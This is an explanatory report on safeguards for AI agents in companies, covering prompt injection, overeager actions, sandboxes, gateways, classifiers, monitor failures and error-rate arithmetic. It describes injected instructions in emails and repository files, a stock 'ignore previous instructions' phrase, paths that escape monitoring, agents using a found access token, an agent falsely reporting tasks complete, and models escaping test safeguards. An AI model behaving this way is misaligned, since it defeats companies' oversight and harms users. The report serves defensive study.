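# Guardrails for AI agents in companies: safeguards, abuse detection, incident response and how well they work

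## What can go wrong when a company deploys an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read or change other systems. A chatbot answers a question about an unpaid bill, whereas an agent can look up the bill, compare it with the order, pay it and email the supplier. Companies use agents to write software, handle documents and deal with customers, and all major US banks use them in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

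A guardrail is any safeguard outside the model's training that limits, checks or records what a deployed agent does. Some are enforced controls, meaning permissions, network rules or code whose limits hold whatever the model outputs. Others are model-based checks, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a second language model assesses, sometimes wrongly, whether a text, an action or a whole session is acceptable. Some security writers use "guardrail" only for the instructions and constraints inside the AI system itself.

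### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software called the harness. The harness gives the model instructions and context (the text it works from) and connects it to tools and to a place where programs can run. The model's output may include a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read data or act on another system. The harness passes on the request and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next step. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one session is called the trajectory.

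Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an agent's work in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting, which runs until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input. Its example is an agent that files travel receipts. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask permission to look up the company's expense policy and then try again using what it found, though nobody programmed those steps in advance.

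Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform, which people easily confuse with it. The environment is the files, browsers, databases and other systems in which the agent acts. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel through which a customer gets the agent. A fault can occur in any of the three while the model works as intended.

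Agents also differ in how much they may do without asking. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. At level 0 a system only makes recommendations, and at level 1 it assists a human operator. A level 2 agent carries out parts of a workflow alone but needs approval at critical points, and a level 3 agent plans and executes the whole workflow with little or no human intervention. The levels describe authority, so the same model can be used in a level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent.

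This is a new problem for companies because agents work differently from both employees and conventional software. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how each processes an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, and asks someone if a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the related correspondence, and chooses among its tools.

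Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew it. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the payment limit, every technical check passes. But a renewal is a contract, and the company gave the agent access to the payment system without authorising it to enter into contracts. The employee would have recognised a new commitment and escalated it, and the conventional software would have stopped.

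An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do after all enforced controls apply. A completed effect is a change or disclosure that happened, rather than an attempt that a control blocked. If the payment system refuses every new commitment until a manager approves it, an unapproved renewal payment is outside the blast radius, even if the model keeps attempting it.

### Causes of harm

The subscription renewal is an overeager action, a step that helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a failure of authorisation rather than capability, since the agent can complete the stated task and still do damage on the way. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures actions against the user's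 "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It scores the size of the overstep separately from its consequences, such as whether anyone can reverse the action and what is at stake in the affected systems. A small overstep can have serious consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an assistant that was booking gym classes for its user when it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

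An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of a safeguard for coding agents, describes an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a private test copy. An invoice agent might likewise pay the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. A rough way to tell the two causes apart is to ask whether the user would have approved the action if the agent had been right about the situation. The user would have approved the mistaken payment on that basis, but not the renewal, because there the agent had the facts right and lacked the authority.

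In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent will read, in order to divert it from its user's task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need a company account or a stolen password, and sending an invoice with hidden instructions could be enough to attack an agent that processes invoices.

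Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an agent for a harmful or forbidden purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to most of the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no right to delete logs. In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged system to act for them. A customer could try the same on an agent that issues refunds. Other people misuse agents against third parties, for instance by directing an agent to break into someone else's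 network.

The last cause is a model that pursues an aim of its own, which researchers call misalignment. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists it as a separate class of security risk that remains even if nobody has attacked or tampered with the model. A milder, related problem is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its objective but defeats its purpose. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. A more serious case would be an agent that misreports its actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. This is weak evidence about the present, because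 it predates the summer of 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and gained access to outside systems.

These categories sometimes overlap. The Australian agency classifies the gym booking as specification gaming, but under Anthropic's definitions it would count as overeager. Anthropic points out that the cause hardly matters at the moment of action, because the defence is to block the action in every case. But a guardrail can only do this if it recognises the action as wrong, which depends partly on the cause. A check that compares each action with the user's request can catch the subscription renewal, since no one asked for it. It is less likely to catch a malicious employee who asks the agent to delete the logs, because the action matches the request. The company also needs to know the cause afterwards, to decide whether to narrow a permission, warn other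 recipients of a poisoned document or suspend someone's account.

### Who controls what

Up to three parties are involved in running an agent: the company that deploys it, the firm that runs the platform and its harness, and the model provider. One firm can fill two of these roles. OpenAI distinguishes two basic arrangements. With an enterprise-managed agent, the company runs the agent on infrastructure it controls and manages the credentials and access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes the text the company sends. With a platform-managed agent, the platform operator does more of the work, including securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate from other customers' data. The company still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions.

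In a mixed deployment, a harness on a provider's servers may call a connector inside the company's own network. OpenAI notes that the company must still manage that connector. It also warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the surrounding machine or network. Isolation depends on how the execution environment is set up.

For the invoice agent, the provider can train the model to ask before it makes a commitment, the platform can offer an approval step, and the company can set the rule in its own payment system. A model provider may notice the same attack against many customers without learning whether any payment went through, while the company can see the payment in its accounts but can't see what happens to other customers.

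OpenAI holds that the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the result. Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio agrees in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026). He would make the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome and the head of information security responsible for the guardrails. Both speak as vendors, and vendors benefit from a rule that never blames them. Anthropic spreads responsibility more widely, writing that security depends on choices by every party involved. The Australian guidance gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators. It also warns that when several agents pass work along a chain, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

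### Misses, false alarms and precision

A check can err in two ways, by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. In a made-up example, a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions in a week, and 100 of them are dangerous.

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All actions | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

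The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Researchers often report the share it catches instead, here 80%, and call it recall or sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks or flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the alarms are therefore false, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

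Precision falls further as danger becomes rarer. With 10 dangerous actions in the 10,000 and the same two error rates, the check would stop 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of about 7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for AI models, uses the general formula, which in the terms above reads

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

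where π is the share of all actions that are dangerous, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate.

The effect can greatly lower a detector's published precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detectors of failed agent runs, on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. It also calculates precision under more realistic conditions. A detector that catches 63% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 0.25 if one run in twenty failed and 0.06 if one in a hundred did. Precision also depends on the choice of harmless examples. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.117 against ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 against cases that were harder to tell from real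 hijackings.

An error rate per action is also different from an error rate per session, even when both have the same name. If an agent makes 100 harmless tool calls in a session, and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 63% of such sessions will contain at least one false alarm. Misses accumulate in the same way. If an agent attempts five dangerous actions against a check with a 20% miss rate, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one through, again assuming the errors are independent.

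### Alarms, stopped actions and reduced harm

Error rates describe how a check handles the actions it examines, but they don't settle whether the company is better off. One can judge a safeguard's results at three levels: whether it raises an alarm, whether it stops an action, and whether less harm follows.

An alarm can't prevent harm if it arrives after the payment has gone out or if nobody has time to read it. Even a quick response can be incomplete. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may leave another service with a valid access token, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

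Blocking an action does not always reduce harm. The payment system may refuse the renewal, but the agent can still commit the company to the contract by accepting the vendor's terms by email. In OpenAI's example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring approval before sending does not undo the reading or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. Some blocked actions would have done no damage, and blocking useful ones can itself cause harm, for example when a subscription lapses and invoice processing stops. Strict controls can also drive employees to tools that the company does not supervise, and a criminal who loses an account with one provider may open one elsewhere.

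To show that a safeguard reduced harm, a company has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A count of blocked attempts doesn't provide that comparison. A safeguard can also reduce harm without triggering alerts. A company that never gives its invoice agent the power to sign contracts may have no alerts to count and still be safer than one whose monitor catches most attempts to sign them.

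Evidence on guardrails comes from several kinds of sources, which measure different things. Controlled experiments compare outcomes with and without a safeguard, usually on a narrow task. Simulated attacks can measure error rates because the testers know which actions are dangerous. Some also record whether the attack achieved its goal. Records of daily use show how often checks raise alarms in real work, but someone must judge afterwards which alarms were correct. Model providers' reports on banned accounts cover only the abuse the providers found. Incident reports describe what happened in detail but rarely include the number of sessions without an incident for comparison. Surveys record what managers know or believe about their own companies.

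## The safeguards placed around an agent

OpenAI's enterprise guide uses a small coding task to show how safeguards work together. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a component that reads structured text. The agent may inspect the code in the company's private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change that someone else must accept). It may not bypass security controls or put code into production. One of the files it reads contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

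A package is code written by someone else. Installing one can run that code immediately, with whatever access the agent has, so harm can begin before anyone reviews the bug fix.

### One request, layer by layer

The simplest safeguard is written instructions. Teams often keep a rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the repository, and the harness adds it to the model's context. The file might say that the agent may install only approved packages, but nothing checks whether the agent complies. The rule and any instruction planted by an attacker both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence.

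OpenAI recommends that the company issue a task token when the developer starts the job. The token is a digital pass tied to the person who asked for the work, the agent doing it and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific system and action. In the parser job, these would let the agent open a draft pull request but not merge it into the main code, and the repository server would enforce that limit. Credentials do little to keep the package out, because anyone can download from public package registries without logging in, but they do limit what the package's code can reach once it runs. They don't affect the quality of permitted work, so a pull request that the credentials allow can still contain harmful code.

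A tool gateway is a server between the harness and its tools that checks each tool call against a policy. It receives the tool's name and the details of the request, so it can allow an agent to search the bug tracker but not change it. OpenAI advises companies to keep a register of approved tools and to review a tool again when it changes, since an update can add write access to a read-only connection. Companies should also test tools in combination, because a tool that reads customer data and one that sends messages may each be acceptable alone but together could leak the data. The gateway checks only the calls sent through it, so it cannot block an agent from installing a package by typing a command in its own shell.

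A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can use. If the package registry is not among the permitted addresses, the agent can't download the package from it by any method. If the package arrives some other way, its code still can't send data to an unknown server. Anthropic argues that the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, would prevent even a successful prompt injection from stealing the user's login keys or contacting the attacker. That holds only if the sandbox has no flaws and no permitted address can pass the data on. A sandbox also restricts access without regard to purpose. If an address is permitted, the agent can download a malicious package from it as easily as a good one. The agent can also disable a security test inside the project, because it needs to be able to edit the project's files to do its work.

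Content screening examines what the agent reads. In Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with automated checks, a probe scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the model's context. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning, but the content still reaches the model. A line that begins "ignore previous instructions" is easier to recognise than a setup note recommending a malicious package for faster parsing, because the note looks like ordinary documentation.

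Action checks assess a tool call before it runs. The auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files the agent has read. It therefore can't detect that a planted file prompted the installation, but that may not matter, because the developer never asked for the package. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the default rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). They allow packages that the project already lists, provided the agent has not altered the list during the session, and exclude packages that the agent picked itself. The classifier should therefore block the planted package. The instruction to disable a test might still succeed, because auto mode permits edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, and disabling a test can be such an edit. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits later.

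A person can approve a single action by an agent or its finished work. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Someone reviewing a pull request may notice a disabled test or miss it in a long list of changes, but they can't stop installation code that has already run.

Logging lets the company reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't stop anything. The minimum record in OpenAI's guide includes who started the task, which agent ran it, each tool action and its destination, the controls' decisions, and the resulting change. No single log contains all this. The gateway records attempted actions, the machine records which programs ran, and the harness can record the context in which the agent acted. A company that kept only gateway logs would have no record of a package the agent installed through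 the shell.

In OpenAI's parser job, which is a worked example rather than a test, the agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the harm does not reach production.

### A rules file tested against a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure how much a 278-word rules file affects the behavior of four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on up to 20 small repositories with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Their usual permission prompts were off. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code beforehand and took the results from records that the agents could not change.

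Three of the agents also faced four temptations, with 15 runs per condition for each. In one, which closely resembles the parser job, a file in the repository recommended an invented package for work that standard tools could do. Agents added the package in one of the 15 runs with the neutral file, and in none of the runs with the rules file or without either file. The rules had little to prevent because the agents mostly ignored the recommendation even without them.

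The other temptations involved a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive administrative command, and a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere. For these, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the service. The gate was a filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file, and the service refused them in 3 of those 7.

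These numbers don't show whether the rules changed behaviour. An error in the run script put the gate in front of every run in the no-file and rules-file conditions, so Dhuri could not compare how often agents would have made forbidden requests without it. The gate's perfect record is also unsurprising, because its list already contained the exact requests that the study treated as forbidden. The best hint that the file mattered comes from OpenCode. In all 5 runs without the file, it used an access token it had found. In the 5 runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

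The file also unexpectedly lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' rates moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule required certain operations to carry a key that prevents accidental repetition, and Codex CLI required the key even in parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri accepts that the file's wording supports Codex CLI's reading. Three agents interpreted the same sentence differently, which makes a rules file hard to rely on as a control even when every agent tries to follow it.

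### Enforced controls and model-based checks

Credential limits, gateway rules, sandboxes and repository policies are enforced controls. Content screening and the auto mode classifier are model-based checks. A rules file can only influence the model, so it fits neither category.

Willison wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. He remains unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". Such a defence may allow a request it blocked the day before, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version passes. A fixed rule treats the same request the same way every time, so a company can test it and know what it will do.

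Even a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can be wrong, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs it would misclassify. Fixed rules can be wrong too, but people can read them and see what they permit.

Willison's example shows how both auto mode and a sandbox can fail. On the day he wrote, a supply-chain attack had hit LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Auto mode's defaults allow an agent to install packages the project already lists, and if the list doesn't fix an exact version, the agent may download a compromised one. A sandbox with access to the package registry would allow the same download, but it could then block the malicious code from reading a private key or sending it out.

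Anthropic makes the main argument against relying on a strict sandbox, which is that someone has to configure it for each new capability and that any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The parser job might need an updated package or a test that calls an outside service, and every exception increases the damage the agent could do. An internal registry of approved packages would avoid some of these exceptions, but someone must keep it current. Anthropic designed auto mode largely for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether, and has since made it the default on several plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, so the disagreement is about what to use when a strict sandbox gets in the way.

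OpenAI says a fixed policy should block an unapproved destination or a payment above a threshold, while a model can point out ambiguous cases and recommend that a person decide. Model-based advice should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. For the parser job, the repository enforces the ban on merging, and a model can help judge whether the fix needs a new package. This division works well where a company can state its limits in advance. It helps less with overeager actions, which are often wrong only because they go beyond what a particular user meant.

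### Which actions a control can check

An enforced control can restrict only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a command run in a separate process or a direct network connection. They compared these paths with eight placements for a control, including no control. The deepest placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which other programs reach files and the network. The table gives the number of paths on which each control could examine an action. A few further paths depend on how a company connects its systems.

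| Placement of the control | Paths checked, of 15 |
|---|---:|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 blocked |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3, and 1 blocked |
| Permission system inside the harness | 5 |
| Permission system inside the harness plus a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 |
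| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

Safeguards placed outside the kernel all miss five kinds of action: file or network operations that a tool performs within the harness process, requests through a local go-between program, jobs handed to a scheduler, actions by processes that keep running after a tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Combining these safeguards doesn't help, because none of them receives these actions. For example, if the parser agent installs the package through the harness's shell tool, the permission system can examine the command. But if the package leaves a program running in the background, no safeguard outside the kernel checks what that program does later.

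To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues used a script, with no language model, to replay the same 15 actions under each placement. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took effect. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. On these counts, the two approaches together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not run that combination.

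Placing a control in the kernel also has drawbacks. Kernel records contain file names and network addresses but not the tool call or session behind them, and they mix in activity from unrelated programs. A kernel control could block the package's connection to an unknown server, but it could not compare the installation with what the developer asked for.

The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than testing. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths with help from two AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

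### Findings that never reach a decision

A check can also fail after it has found the problem. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes a case in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening what goes into and out of language models. A pattern detector correctly reported a match, but the software never passed the result to the part that blocks text, so the text went through.

Liao looked for such faults in public fixes to frameworks for building AI applications. For each candidate, Liao placed a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool, where the fix had changed the code, then ran the versions from before and after the fix. A case counted only if the older version missed the marker and the fixed version handled it properly. This confirmed 18 failures in 11 groups of projects, and 14 of them affected points where software should block, interrupt or otherwise control an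 action.

In five of the faults, the monitor did not read the part of the data that contained the evidence. In five others, including the NeMo case, the detector's result did not trigger the action it should have. In four, two records of the same event conflicted and the monitor relied on the wrong one. In the last four, the monitor did not inspect newer kinds of input or output, such as images or streamed text.

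Liao searched for likely repairs, so the study shows that these failures happen but not how common they are. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later review of 300 recent change requests found one, with three unresolved. Each of the 18 cases compares a faulty version with a repaired one, not with an earlier working version, so they don't prove that an update broke a monitor that once worked. These failures can go unnoticed because the rest of the application keeps running. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed while the safety check was broken. A company can check for such failures by planting a harmless marker after every update and confirming that the software blocks it, not just that the detector runs.

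### How layers combine

Companies use several layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The chance that a dangerous action gets past all of them is the product of each layer's miss rate, given that the earlier layers missed:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n\mid M_1,\ldots,M_{n-1})$$

Here $M_i$ means that layer $i$ fails to stop the action. The formula is always true, but people go wrong when they multiply each layer's miss rate on all dangerous actions instead of its miss rate on the actions that the earlier layers missed.

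A company can't work out how many dangerous actions will get past two safeguards from their separate miss rates alone, because the answer depends on how much the misses overlap. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. A gateway misses 20 of them, and a classifier tested on the same 100 misses 10. If the errors are independent, the classifier misses 10% of the 20 that pass the gateway, so 2 get through. If the classifier's 10 misses are all among the gateway's 20, 10 get through. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, none get through.

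Layers that share no code can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are crude, and two checks each catch all of them. The other half are subtle, and each check misses 40% of those. Each check then misses 20% of all attacks, and multiplying the two rates gives 4% as the share that passes both. The actual share is 8%, because 16% of the subtle attacks (40% of 40%) pass both checks. An attacker who learns to send only subtle attacks will succeed 16% of the time.

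Extra layers do not help with the most serious blind spots. Toyoda and colleagues found five paths that gateways and harness controls cannot reach. Every such control has a miss rate of 100% on these paths, so adding more of them does not reduce the risk. The fault in NeMo Guardrails suggests that detectors can also fail together if they all pass their findings to one component and that component drops them.

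Designers can try to make safeguards less likely to fail on the same attack. In Anthropic's auto mode, a hidden instruction must get past the probe and then lead the agent to make a tool call that the classifier classifies as safe. The classifier never receives the text that misled the agent, so that text can't mislead it directly. Anthropic concludes that getting past both safeguards is significantly harder than getting past either alone. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no combined miss rate.

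Only layers that stop an action reduce this probability, so a log or a warning that the agent ignores does not lower it. Extra layers also create more false alarms. Five independent checks that each block 1% of harmless actions would together block about 5%.

### What the guidance rests on

Three sets of guidance recommend broadly similar safeguards. OpenAI's guide, from August 2026, advises companies to enforce each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. For instance, the payment system should apply the spending threshold, and the repository should block unsafe changes.

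The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public for views on agent security. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent requests in the filings included a deterministic enforcement layer, narrowly scoped credentials and more human oversight where risks are higher. These are the opinions of people and organisations that chose to respond. They also asked for standard evaluation methods, which suggests that they consider the existing ones inadequate.

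OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. OWASP (2025) says the list draws on more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. It promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting access, because an agent with few permissions may still use them without asking. OWASP (2026) has also taken over a technical standard for runtime controls. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines connection points in agent platforms that let companies enforce the same policies across different products. If those connection points handle only the actions that the harness dispatches, they will have the same gaps that Toyoda and colleagues identified.

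| Recommendation | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on written instructions alone | OpenAI | Security practice; Dhuri's test was too small to measure the effect on forbidden actions |
| Enforce limits outside the model | OpenAI, OWASP, responses to CAISI | Security practice; Toyoda and colleagues measured which actions such limits reach, but not whether less harm followed |
| Test controls at the point where they should act | OpenAI | Security practice, supported by the failures that Toyoda and colleagues and Liao reproduced |
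| Use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | OpenAI, responses to CAISI | Security practice |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | OpenAI, responses to CAISI | Security practice |

Advice based on security practice can be sound even without experiments. If the repository server blocks the parser agent's credential from merging code, the agent can't merge code with it. But companies would need measurements to learn how often they set such permissions wrongly, how often agents find another route, and how much useful work the limits prevent. OpenAI's guide gives no figures on any of these.

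## Human approval and automated checks compared

Much of the guidance on agents recommends that a person approve risky actions. This prevents harm only if the person reads the request, understands it and refuses when something is wrong. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

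According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a model-based check. Whether this made companies safer depends on how often the check makes mistakes and how well people reviewed the agent's actions before.

### How auto mode decides on a tool call

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, kept on one developer's machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a tool call like this goes through up to six steps:

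1. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules that the user or the company has written. A deny rule blocks the call, and an ask rule brings up a prompt for a person, even in auto mode.
2. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule, for example one for running the project's tests. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the check.
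3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast filter answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the call runs.
5. If the filter flags the call, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It can clear the call or block it.
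6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in. If no user is present, the run ends.

The deletion command would go to the classifier, which Anthropic expects to block it because the request was vague, the deletion cannot be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

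The classifier works from rules written in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a few hard rules, such as the ban on sending data to outsiders, apply even if the user asks for the action. The user can override the softer rules by naming the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Because a model interprets even the hard rules, a company that needs an enforced control has to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

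When an agent passes part of its job to a second agent, the classifier checks the handover too. Inside the second agent's session, the first agent's instructions look like the user's own, so without this check an unauthorised task would appear to have the user's approval.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds tool results because they could carry hidden instructions, and the agent's own messages because they could contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user approved the action earlier.

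Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When theAI agent's messages and the tool results were included, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent more opportunity to present its behaviour favourably. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

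The restriction also removes useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic has since restored some information by giving the classifier the project's CLAUDE.md rules file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, identifying the changes at risk.

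### Error rates at launch

Anthropic published three tests in March 2026. One measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The other two measured misses, one on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and the other on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
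|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. In exchange, it releases 39 synthetic leaks that the filter had caught and more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions. (The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic does not explain why.)

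The tradeoff makes sense if the alternative is an agent that nobody can use. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless calls would almost certainly contain a false alarm with the filter alone, but would have only a 33% chance of one with both stages. Each false alarm usually leads to one retry, since the agent can look for another route without waiting for a person.

The 17% figure corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

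$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The published miss rate on actions of this kind is about 17% (9 of 52), but with so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% Wilson interval).

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on those.

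In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

These results describe the March version of auto mode. The default rules that Willison quoted that month blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a repository's main branch. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the defaults allow this in the repository where the agent is working, so a company that wants a person to check those changes now has to add its own ask rule.

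### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared the classifier with people, which none of the March tests had done. It hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

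The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

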